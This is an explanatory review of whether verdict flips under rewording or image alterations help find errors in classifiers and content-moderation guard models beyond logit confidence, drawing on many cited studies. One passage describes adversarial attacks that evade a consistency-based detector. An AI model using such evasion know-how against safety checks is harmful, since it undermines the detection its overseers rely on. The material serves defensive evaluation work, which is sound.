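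Training a probe on labelled mistakes can help detect errors that a model repeats across its answers, which don't show up as disagreement. Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on the internal activity of models judging their own solutions to maths problems. When reviewers could check 5% of the answers, the probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the verdict token's probability did (median 7.4). The probe worked less well on a different set of problems, so a moderation team would need labelled errors from its own traffic.

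Another option is to ask the model a different question. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied models that check claims against evidence and answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". Given mixed evidence on whether face masks cause a lack of oxygen, a panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the correct label was "conflicting". Xu then asked individual models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. The two models that gave usable results reported a conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side, and in less than 12% of the cases where they had been right to pick one.

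## When disagreement adds information and when it repeats confidence

Altered inputs, extra models and repeated answers all take more compute than a single pass, yet in many comparisons they ranked errors only slightly better than logit confidence, or worse. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) offers an explanation for altered inputs. An alteration can flip a verdict only if it changes the logits enough to overcome the margin, which the original pass already gives. Counting flips can therefore add information only if right and wrong verdicts with the same original logits react differently to the alteration.

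### How large a change a flip requires

Let $m$ be the original margin, $\Delta_1$ the change in the top label's logit and $\Delta_2$ the change in the other label's logit. The margin on the altered version is

$$m' = m + \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

The verdict flips when the other label catches up, which requires $\Delta_2 - \Delta_1 \ge m$. That difference is at most $|\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2|$. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$, $(a+b)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$, because the right side minus the left is $(a-b)^2$. Taking square roots gives

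$$m \le |\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2}$$

The last square root is the size of the logit change, so the top label can flip only if the margin $m$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that size. The rule also holds with more than two labels, because every other label's logit starts at least $m$ below the top label's.

For a post with a margin of 2.0, a change of (−0.8, +0.8) has a size of 1.13 and reduces the margin by $\sqrt{2} \times 1.13 \approx 1.6$, to 0.4, so the verdict stands. A change of (−1.2, +1.2) has a size of 1.70 and reduces the margin by $\sqrt{2} \times 1.70 \approx 2.4$, to −0.4, so the verdict flips. The direction of the change also matters, since (+1.2, −1.2) is just as large but widens the margin to 4.4.

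The inequality holds for any model that picks the label with the largest logit, including image classifiers and guard models that read text.

### The redundancy condition

Anyone who knows the original logits $z$ and the changes $\Delta$ can work out which versions flip and how much the confidence moves. Suppose that, among items with the same original logits, the changes are unrelated to whether the verdict is right:

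$$P(\text{right} \mid z, \Delta) = P(\text{right} \mid z)$$

Kalita and Singh call this the redundancy condition. When it holds, knowing the flips doesn't change the chance that a verdict is right, so no score that includes them can rank errors better than the best score based on the original logits alone.

Flips can still look useful in that case. Suppose a team rewords 200 posts, half with a margin of 1 and half with a margin of 4:

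| Posts | Wrong verdicts | Verdicts that flip | Wrong among those that flip | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a margin of 1 | 20 | 30 | 6 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| 100 with a margin of 4 | 2 | 0 | – | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| All 200 | 22 | 30 | 6 (20%) | 16 of 170 (9%) |

Across all 200 posts, verdicts that flip are about twice as likely to be wrong as those that don't. But at a margin of 1 they are no more likely to be wrong, and a reviewer who picked 30 low-margin posts at random would find as many errors on average, without any rewording. Flips would add information if, say, 60% of the wrong verdicts at that margin flipped and only 30% of the right ones did, because a third of the flipped verdicts would then be wrong.

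A study therefore has to compare items with similar margins, not just show that unstable verdicts are wrong more often, before it can conclude that flips themselves help identify errors.

### Tests on image classifiers

Kalita and Singh altered each image in six mild ways: a rotation of two degrees, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages the share of altered versions that get the same verdict as the original and 1 minus the mean change in confidence. They compared how well this score and logit confidence rank errors in 201 evaluations on photographs of objects, photographs of scenes and retinal scans.

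| Networks | Evaluations | AUROC, logit confidence | AUROC, consistency score | AUROC, share that keep the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks fully trained on small photographs | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| A mixed group of 13 models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five final layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

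The frozen networks were pretrained on other photographs, and only their last layer was trained on the new task. For the convolutional networks, the consistency score was 0.057 below confidence (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The consistency score needed seven passes per image and took 8 to 15 times as long as confidence to compute.

A direct test of the redundancy condition sorted the images from 84 evaluations of frozen networks into ten groups by margin, then checked within each group whether the size of the logit change separated right verdicts from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance, and it exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90, where a review team most needs a second signal, the share of versions that kept the verdict had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

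Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, found a similar pattern in microscope images of tissue. They rotated and mirrored each image and averaged the eight predictions. The margin of the prediction on the original image predicted which verdicts would change (AUROC 0.947), while two measures of how far the model's internal representation moved reached only 0.57 and 0.59. Among the changed verdicts, however, neither the margin nor the entropy of the original pass reliably distinguished corrections from new errors (AUROC about 0.56).

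The extra passes are still useful. Across the models Chen and colleagues tested, averaging corrected 1.6 predictions for every one it made wrong. But it seems better to use the passes selectively. When they averaged predictions for only the 21% of images with the highest entropy, models specialised in tissue images kept about 85% of the accuracy gain on their hardest dataset.

### Averaging the versions instead of counting flips

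One result favoured augmentation. Kalita and Singh averaged the fully trained networks' predictions over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each photograph. The confidence of that average ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single pass. They had predicted that no score of this kind would beat single-pass confidence on undamaged images, and they report that this prediction failed.

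Averaging scores across the copies improved on single-pass confidence in only one group of models. In the mixed group of 13, the average and single-pass confidence both scored 0.865, while agreement among the copies scored 0.742. Agreement counts only the verdicts, so it discards how close each copy came to the decision boundary, which an average retains. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote lost about 30% of the accuracy gain from averaging.

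Kalita and Singh argue that this fits their theory, because averaging can improve the estimate of the original probability, whereas agreement adds a noisier measurement of that probability. That explanation is incomplete, because the average also depends only on the original logits and their changes, so under the redundancy condition it couldn't beat the best possible use of the original logits. Either logit confidence was not the best use of those logits, or mirroring and shifting moved right and wrong verdicts differently. We can't tell which from the test within margin groups, because it covered only the frozen networks and their six mild alterations, and it measured the size of the logit change but not its direction.

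For a moderation team that already pays for several versions of each post, the average is worth testing before the flip count.

### A certificate that a verdict will not flip

The inequality also allows a team to predict, from one pass, which verdicts will survive a set of alterations. Kalita and Singh do this with a form of conformal prediction:

1. Take a calibration set of, say, 1,000 unlabelled items and run the model on the original and altered versions of each. For each item, record $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of its largest logit change.
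2. Set the threshold as in ordinary conformal prediction. For an allowed failure rate of 5%, it is the 951st lowest of the 1,000 values.
3. Run the model once on each new item and certify the verdict if its margin exceeds the threshold.

A certified verdict can flip only if the item's recorded value is at least as large as its margin, and therefore above the threshold. On average, at most 5% of new items have a recorded value above the threshold, provided they come from the same source as the calibration items.

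The guarantee held in all 84 evaluations. At the 5% level, the rule certified 23.2% of images on average, and 98.9% of the certified verdicts were right, compared with 82.6% of the others. The share certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on small photographs to 63.5% for transformers on a set of larger ones.

The 5% is a share of all items, so with only 23.2% of verdicts certified, the guarantee alone would allow about a fifth of those to flip. In practice, only 0.02% of images were both certified and flipped.

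A certificate of stability also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. It is a cut-off on the margin, so it can't detect confident errors that have a large margin. It is mainly useful for letting a team skip altering items that are very unlikely to flip. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) derives a similar rule for text classifiers, whose logits can shift slightly with server conditions. The label can't change if the margin is more than twice the largest change in any single logit.

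### Noise and deliberate attacks

The redundancy condition can fail when something has distorted the original output. Kalita and Singh tested this with CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 19 kinds of damage. The consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's on the four kinds of noise, but about 0.04 lower on blurred photographs.

Noise had made the networks overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. Blurring a noisy photograph removes some of the noise, so a verdict that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Two noisy photographs can have the same logits when noise produced the margin in only one of them, and blurring helps distinguish the two. The change in confidence and verdict after blurring, used alone, ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

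The gain did not transfer to new kinds of damage. Kalita and Singh trained a small model to combine consistency with confidence and measured how much consistency improved the AUROC on noisy photographs:

| Labelled examples used for training | Gain on noisy photographs |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| All other kinds of damage, including other noise | +0.067 |
| Undamaged photographs only | +0.009 |
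| All kinds of damage except noise | +0.002 |

Adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046 when the test photographs were blurred and the training examples had every other kind of damage. The plain consistency score needs no training, but it does worse than the margin on blur, so a team would still have to know that the damage was noise.

The gap between the consistency score and confidence was larger for attacks, which change an image's pixels slightly so that a network gives it the wrong label with high confidence. At the smallest of three attack strengths, the consistency score separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for confidence. At the greatest strength, the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.02.

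These numbers make confidence look less informative than it is. An AUROC of 0.02 means that attacked images nearly always had higher confidence than clean ones. Treating very high confidence as suspicious would raise the AUROC to 0.98, well above that of the consistency score. At the smallest attack strength, the reversed AUROC would be only 0.63, so consistency still does better there. An attacker could also defeat the reversed rule by stopping as soon as the label changes, before confidence gets very high.

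An attacker who knows about the consistency check can defeat it too. When Kalita and Singh simulated such an attacker, the attacked images became more stable than clean ones and detection fell below chance, but few of the attacks still changed the network's verdict. This trade-off between evading detection and changing the verdict comes from one form of attack, and a better one might avoid it.

The consistency score did not have this advantage on unfamiliar images. The same networks had been trained on ten categories of animals and vehicles. When they were tested with photographs of house numbers, confidence identified the unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.841 for the consistency score. Kahl and colleagues got good results from disagreement on unfamiliar street scenes, so the outcome probably depends on the model and the alterations.

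### Stable but wrong

A model can give the same wrong verdict on every version of an item. Kalita and Singh found many such cases in a set of small retinal scans with four possible labels. One frozen network was right on only 63% of the scans, but its verdict stayed the same under 91% of the alterations. It correctly identified 12% of the scans that showed drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, and its wrong verdicts on those scans were as stable as its other verdicts.

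They first suspected that features learned from everyday photographs were poorly suited to retinal scans. But a network trained only on retinal scans had the same problem. It classified 75% of the scans correctly, and its prediction stayed the same for 95% of the altered versions.

Part of the cause was that label frequencies differed between the training and test scans. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans and normal eyes 47%, while each label made up a quarter of the test scans. Training had biased the networks towards the common labels, and small changes to an image did not remove that bias.

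A correction for this adds $\ln(\text{test share}/\text{training share})$ to each label's logit. The logit for "drusen" rises by 1.14 and the logit for "normal" falls by 0.64, which cuts the lead of "normal" over "drusen" by about 1.8. Across all the retinal models, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. It closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and average consistency, and the rest is unexplained.

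Kalita and Singh then reproduced the problem on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from a training set. They tested the network on equal numbers of photographs from every category. It classified only 9% of the birds and cats correctly, yet it gave 82% of their altered versions the same label as the original.

A guard model could fail in the same way if its training data contained few examples of a kind of abuse that later became common. Rewording the missed posts might not change the verdicts, but a labelled sample of recent posts would reveal the errors.

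Text classifiers also make stable errors. *UTS at PsyDefDetect* (2026) describes a system that sorts text by psychological defence mechanism. Overall, 73% of its stable predictions were right, compared with 39% of its unstable ones. On four rare classes, however, unstable predictions were more accurate, and between 59% and 80% of the stable ones were wrong.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examined 23,170 results from language models given questions that had been changed in various ways. About 5% were highly consistent and wrong, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants of the question. A majority vote over the variants would repeat those errors.

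### Whether rewording behaves like a mild alteration

The theorem applies to text, but the tests of the redundancy condition used images that the alterations barely changed. A reworded post may share few words with the original, so rewording could change the model's logits more than those alterations did.

Rewording a text input is more likely to flip a model's answer when the model's original margin was small. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked a medical model yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, each with about five rewordings. Entropy on the original question predicted which answers would flip (AUROC 0.823) and which were wrong (AUROC 0.862). When the model answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, the error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3% and the share of answers that flipped fell from 12.1%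 to 5.7%.

Those figures come from a version fine-tuned to answer consistently. Before fine-tuning, the model flipped on 74% of the questions but was right on 78.7%. A team that escalated every flip would have sent all of those flipped questions to human reviewers, though the model had answered at least 71% of them correctly, since only 21.3% of its answers overall were wrong.

Other changes to text also tend to flip decisions that were already close. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), small edits to French text turned right answers into wrong ones mostly in the quarter of cases with the smallest margins, for all six models. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the instructions given to a language model that compares answers. The model's preference score averaged 0.69 points from a tie where the verdict changed and 1.05 where it did not. Rerunning the same instructions changed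 43% of the verdicts that had been exact ties, so a team that counts flips should also measure how many occur without any alteration.

None of these three studies tests the redundancy condition, because none compares right and wrong verdicts at the same margin. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) comes closer. It used factual questions with two possible answers and measured sensitivity to small changes by how far the model's internal state moved. Confident wrong answers were not clearly more sensitive than confident right ones.

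A large change in the logits can also be redundant if it is predictable. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added unrelated passages to yes-or-no questions about images. The new margin was close to a linear function of the old one, $m_c \approx a m_0 + b$, where positive margins mean "yes". For one model, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05. On that line, a "yes" becomes a "no" when the original margin is below $1.05/0.55 = 1.9$, and every "no" stays a "no". If the line fitted perfectly, each flip could be predicted from the original margin and would add no information. The line explained 90% of the variation in that test and between 74% and 86% in the others, so the remaining variation might carry some information.

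Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that rewording affects some items more than others, in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They rewrote 500 multiple-choice questions in six ways and examined those that a model had originally answered correctly. The margin alone predicted which rewrites would produce a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.869 for Qwen3-32B and 0.787 for Gemma 4 31B. Adding two measures of how far the rewrite moved the model's internal state raised these figures to 0.953 and 0.910. In further experiments, changes of the same size had different effects depending on their direction.

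So the size of the movement matters much more here than it did for the mildly altered images, where it was almost unrelated to correctness. But the study left out questions that the model first answered wrongly, so it shows only that rewrites move some right answers further than others, not that they move wrong answers further. If they don't, uneven movement only adds false alarms. At least one rewrite made Qwen's answer wrong on 93 (23%) of the 399 questions it had first answered correctly.

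Two further results weaken the case for measuring movement. On a second set of questions, the original form of the combined score predicted Qwen's failures less well than the margin alone (0.926 against 0.956), though that set had only 15 failures. An AI-assisted audit of a sample of rewrites from the first set rejected more than half because they might have changed the task, although the score worked about equally well on the rewrites that passed.

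Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a possible reason why rewording can move the logits so far. Image classifiers tend to draw pictures of the same category together internally, but Liu and Chu found that in language models with up to 4 billion parameters, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer. Typing errors moved the representation most, and formatting errors moved it more than synonyms did. Larger guard models may behave differently.

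### When the original output is incomplete or hidden

When a guard model reasons before giving its verdict, the margin on the original post reflects only one chain of reasoning. Rewording the post starts a new chain, so a different verdict could reveal uncertainty that the original margin didn't reflect. Running the original post again might also reveal this uncertainty, without the risk of changing the post's meaning.

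When a commercial service hides the logits, even disagreement that merely repeats confidence is useful. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, show when agreement across rewordings would recover the hidden probability. Suppose each rewording adds a random amount $\epsilon$ to the margin $m$. The verdict survives if $m + \epsilon$ is above zero. If $\epsilon$ follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale $s$, then

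$$P(\text{verdict survives}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/s}}$$

With $s = 1$, this is the formula for logit confidence. A post with a margin of 2.2 would keep its verdict in 90% of rewordings, which matches its hidden confidence. With $s = 2$, it would keep its verdict in 75%, the same as its confidence at a temperature of 2. If $s is the same for all posts, their ranking doesn't change. If rewording moves some posts further than others, agreement will rank them differently from confidence, and that ranking may be better or worse.

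Yang and colleagues tested ten rewordings per question on three open models from 2023 whose logits they could read. For Mistral-7B on difficult science questions, agreement among the answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.741 for the logits. But taking the most common answer across the rewordings lowered accuracy from 74% to 60%, and some of the extra errors may have been easy to detect. The Brier score, which also reflects accuracy, was nearly the same for both methods, at 0.509 and 0.503. A team could avoid that loss by keeping the verdict on the original post and using the rewordings only to decide whether a person should check it.

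## Rewording a post or a policy: do unstable verdicts turn out to be wrong?

A team can test a guard model's verdict by changing the wording of the post, the wording of the policy, or the answer format, and a changed verdict means something different in each case.

| What the team changes | What a flip can mean |
|---|---|
| The post or response under review | The verdict depends on the wording, or the rewording changed the right label |
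| The policy or instruction | The verdict depends on the phrasing of the rule, or the new phrasing changed the rule |
| The answer format, such as which letter stands for "flag" | The model favours a letter or a position, since the post and the rule are the same as before |

### How often a flip marks an error

With two labels, a flip on a faithful rewording means that one of the two verdicts is wrong, but it could be either one. Let $a$ be the share of items whose verdict changes from wrong to right, and $b$ the share whose verdict changes from right to wrong. The share that flips is $f = a + b$. If $e_0$ is the error rate on the original items and $e_1$ the error rate on the reworded ones, then $e_0 - e_1 = a - b$, which gives

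$$\frac{a}{f} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e_0 - e_1}{2f}$$

If a model is equally accurate on the original and reworded versions, half of the verdicts that flip were originally wrong. Suppose a guard model gets 10% of posts wrong with either wording, and rewording flips 6% of its verdicts. The original verdict was then wrong for half of the flipped posts, or 3% of all posts. A reviewer who read only the flipped posts would find errors five times as often as by picking posts at random, but would catch only 30% of the errors.

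A 50% error rate among verdicts that flip under rewording doesn't show that rewording detects errors that logit confidence would miss. A calibrated model is also wrong about half the time when its confidence is close to 0.5.

Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation*, tested a toxic-comment classifier by making small random changes to comments on online articles, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The classifier was right on 92.3% of the originals. When they averaged in its prediction for one altered copy, more verdicts went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so fewer than half of the changed verdicts had originally been wrong.

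Four altered copies worked better. Averaging their predictions with the original's corrected more verdicts than it made wrong, and raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points for all nine kinds of word change. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how much the copies agreed. The overlap between them was 0.51 on comments where averaging corrected the verdict and 0.23 where it made a correct verdict wrong. A verdict is therefore more suspect when most versions contradict it than when only one does. Lu and colleagues did not check whether the classifier's confidence would have identified the same comments.

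### Guard models tested on reworded responses

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), the most detailed test of rewording on guard models, counts a response as unstable if the verdict flips on any version of it. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote a response to each prompt taken from ToxiGen, reworded the responses, and then judged which rewordings kept the meaning. Six guard models gave every version a probability of being safe. The table shows the share of responses with at least one flip, grouped by the score of the original response.

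| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

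Confident "unsafe" verdicts were far less stable than equally confident "safe" ones. Logit confidence alone can't show this difference, because a response with a 10% chance of being safe gets the same confidence as one with a 90% chance. But a team can use this difference without generating rewordings, since the same single pass produces both the confidence and the verdict.

The high percentages call for some caution. Each rewording adds another chance for the verdict to flip, so a response can count as unstable even when nearly all its versions get the same verdict.

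The unsafe bands may also hold very few responses. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the counts, but they report in their appendix that 59.09% of all "unsafe" verdicts from Llama Guard 3 8B flipped, which would fit 13 out of 22. By contrast, Granite Guardian 8B must have rated at least about 1,500 responses as confidently safe for a rate of 0.06% to be possible.

The bands also depend on calibration. When Pinneri and Louizos applied temperature scaling to ShieldGemma 9B, the flip rate in its ambiguous band fell from 50% to 3%. Temperature scaling can't change any verdict, so there were as many flips as before. The rate fell because scaling moved many stable responses into the ambiguous band.

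Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Of the pairs it accepted, 64% were rated at least 4, meaning very similar with minor differences, and most of the others were rated between 3 and 4. That share rose to 92% when the filter accepted only pairs with a confidence of at least 98%, but it then found just 6.5% of the pairs rated at least 4. The filter may be more precise on rewordings generated to preserve the meaning, because more of those should be true matches.

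The flip rate measures instability rather than error, because it compares a guard model's verdicts with one another and not with a human label.

A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to measuring error. Pinneri and Louizos used a set of hand-written refusals, which are harmless whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each one an average safety score above 0.95. But on at least one prompt, a refusal that suggested moving on to another topic scored 0.98 lower than the standard refusal. That flip does reveal an error, but in the verdict on the rewording, since the original verdict was right.

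### Training the disagreement away

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all versions of a response the same score. For $n$ versions with safety scores $p_i$, the training minimises the average distance from a shared target $\hat p$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|$$

The target comes from the model's own scores, so the method needs no human labels. Using the mean score as the target made the models less accurate. If five versions score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, the model calls three of them unsafe, but the mean of all five is 0.52, so training would push them all towards a "safe" verdict. The scores of models trained on the mean drifted upwards in this way until some models no longer rated any response as confidently unsafe. Their verdicts flipped less often partly because they called nearly everything safe. Using the median also lowered accuracy.

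The method that worked looks at the shape of the scores:

1. Convert each score to a logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.
2. Use the quartiles to check whether the logits have a long tail on one side.
3. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, set the target at the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, use the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, use the 40th.

In the example, the target is 0.25, so training pushes all five versions towards "unsafe".

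The table shows each guard model before and after this training. Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) come from BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, and the flip rates come from the reworded responses.

| Guard model | Accuracy | ECE | "Unsafe" verdicts that flip | "Safe" verdicts that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 72.5% → 74.5% | 25.6% → 18.3% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
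| Llama Guard 3 1B | 68.7% → 72.0% | 28.3% → 18.5% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80.8% → 82.9% | 8.7% → 12.7% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 4.7% → 8.9% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.7% → 49.1% | 48.3% → 44.4% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.0% → 49.1% | 48.3% → 42.3% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

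Accuracy rose in five of the six models. Some of that gain may come from the deliberately low targets, which move borderline scores below 0.5, rather than from better handling of meaning. Calibration improved in the four models that were badly calibrated at first, but got worse in both Granite Guardian models.

The reported average makes the effect on stability look clearer than it is. The flip rate averaged over the three confidence bands fell by 59%, but that average gives the few unsafe responses as much weight as the far more numerous safe ones. Flips among "safe" verdicts became more common in five of the six models, so the total number of unstable responses may have risen in some of them. The training partly carried over to styles the models had not seen, such as legal language and pirate talk, where flips among confidently safe responses fell in three models and rose in the other three.

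Half of the "unsafe" verdicts from Llama Guard 3 8B still flipped after this training, so a review team would have some spread to use. But the training brings the model's outputs for different versions closer together without checking which was right. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the average flip rate over the three bands fell by 45%, while errors on BeaverTails fell by only 7%. If the same happened on a platform's own posts, a larger share of the remaining errors would be stable, and checking for flips would catch fewer of them. A team could measure spread with a copy of the model from before this training, but it would have to run both models.

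Another approach is to train the disagreement into the model's confidence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, took 1,000 labelled safety cases and presented each one as a prompt, a response, a conversation, a log of an AI agent's actions and a log of several agents working together. For each version $i$, they calculate how much probability the model gives the correct label $y$ on the other versions of the same case:

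$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} p_j(y)$$

Training penalises the model when its confidence on version $i$ differs from $r_i$, and more heavily when the confidence is too high. Suppose the correct label is "unsafe" and the model gives it probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 across the five versions. For the version at 0.95, $r_i$ is the average of the other four, 0.55, so the model is overconfident by 0.40. After training, a single pass should give lower confidence on cases the model handles inconsistently.

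However, the penalty can miss a confident error. On the version at 0.30, the model wrongly answers "safe" with a confidence of 0.70, and its average confidence on the other versions is 0.71. The penalty is almost zero because these two numbers nearly match. Only the ordinary training on correct labels, which runs alongside the penalty, discourages the mistake.

Pham and colleagues tested a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters on agent logs and on policies it had not seen in training. Their full training, which includes a confidence penalty, cut average ECE on three benchmarks from 43% to 8%. ECE was 30% when they left out only the penalty and 18% when they used temperature scaling instead. The model handled 73% to 78% of cases itself with the penalty, compared with 34% to 42% without it. Calibration therefore improved on unfamiliar formats, but a lower ECE doesn't show that the confidence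 scores are any better at separating wrong verdicts from correct ones.

### Rewording the policy instead

Hu reworded the moderation instruction for four general-purpose models on three benchmarks, without changing the items or the order of the answers. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model's main type of error (false alarms or misses) stayed the same. The exception was OLMo-2-7B, which on XSTest went from mostly missing harmful prompts to mostly flagging harmless ones.

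Error rates could still change a lot. Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%. The benchmark has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, so the published rates nearly determine how many verdicts flipped in each direction. The model flagged all the harmful prompts and 97 harmless ones with the original instruction, and 99 harmful and 49 harmless prompts with the reworded one. The rewording must therefore have corrected between 48 and 51 wrong verdicts and introduced between one and four new errors. A team that escalated every flip would have caught about half of the model's original errors, and at least 93% of the escalated verdicts would have been wrong.

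That signal looks excellent only because the team started with the worse instruction. If the platform had already been using the better one, the same prompts would have flipped, but at least 93% of the flipped verdicts would have been correct originally. The test therefore measures the instruction more than any single prompt. Llama-3.1-8B was also an extreme case because it flagged almost everything. On the same benchmark, Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm rate rose only from 34% to 35%.

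In Hu's tests, error rates barely changed when the models ran the same prompts with different random seeds, so random variation explains little of a drop as large as Llama's. Some other models' verdicts vary more between identical runs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured this variation for language models that judge whether an AI agent's actions comply with a safety policy. The researchers ran each identical prompt three times at a temperature of 0 and subtracted the disagreement between those runs from the flip rate. Three annotators had to agree that a rewording preserved the policy in six respects, including its scope, exceptions and the level of risk it allows. For comparison, the researchers also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one.

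| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra flips from an equivalent policy | Flips from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips had nothing to do with the policy, but without the reruns it would have looked like one of the least stable judges. The equivalent rewordings with the largest effects were changing the sentence structure, which flipped an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, and moving the exceptions to the front of the policy, which flipped an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. For every judge, a real change in the policy flipped at least four times as many verdicts as equivalent rewordings did on average, so the figures don't support Weng and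 colleagues' conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones.

Between 18% and 43% of all flips happened on clear cases under an equivalent policy, where one of the two verdicts must be wrong. In one example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge labelled its behaviour unsafe in the original run and in every rerun. When the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy, the verdict changed to safe. The new verdict looks right because the agent had refused, so rewording the policy exposed an error that rerunning the judge did not.

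Rewording a policy also has a practical advantage over rewording posts. A platform has one policy and millions of posts, so people can check a few versions of the policy once and use them for every post. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes such a system, in which human experts check a pool of reworded judging instructions, the model gives a yes-or-no verdict under each, and the average verdict serves as the uncertainty score.

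If a model barely uses the policy, rewording the policy will change few of its verdicts, however many are wrong, so a stable verdict is not necessarily a reliable one. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem in tests on posts from the social network Bluesky. On randomly chosen posts, a version of Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built on, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

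Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy they gave to general-purpose models, from bare label descriptions to detailed rules. About 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same, yet the detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged. A small change in verdicts can have this effect because harmful posts are rare. The human annotators judged only 2.7% of the random posts unsafe. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts under a short policy and only 40 of those under a detailed one, it has changed 4% of its verdicts but dropped half of its flags. Many of the changed verdicts must have been corrections, because the models agreed better with the annotators once they had the rules. However, the longer policy contained information that the shorter one lacked, so this comparison doesn't test equivalent wordings.

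### The missing comparison with confidence

No published study appears to have tested whether spread across rewordings predicts the errors of guard models or toxicity classifiers better than logit confidence does. Such a test would need labelled posts, rewordings that people had checked, and a comparison of right and wrong verdicts with similar margins. Without that comparison, the test could not rule out what Kalita and Singh call redundancy, where verdict flips add no information beyond the margin.

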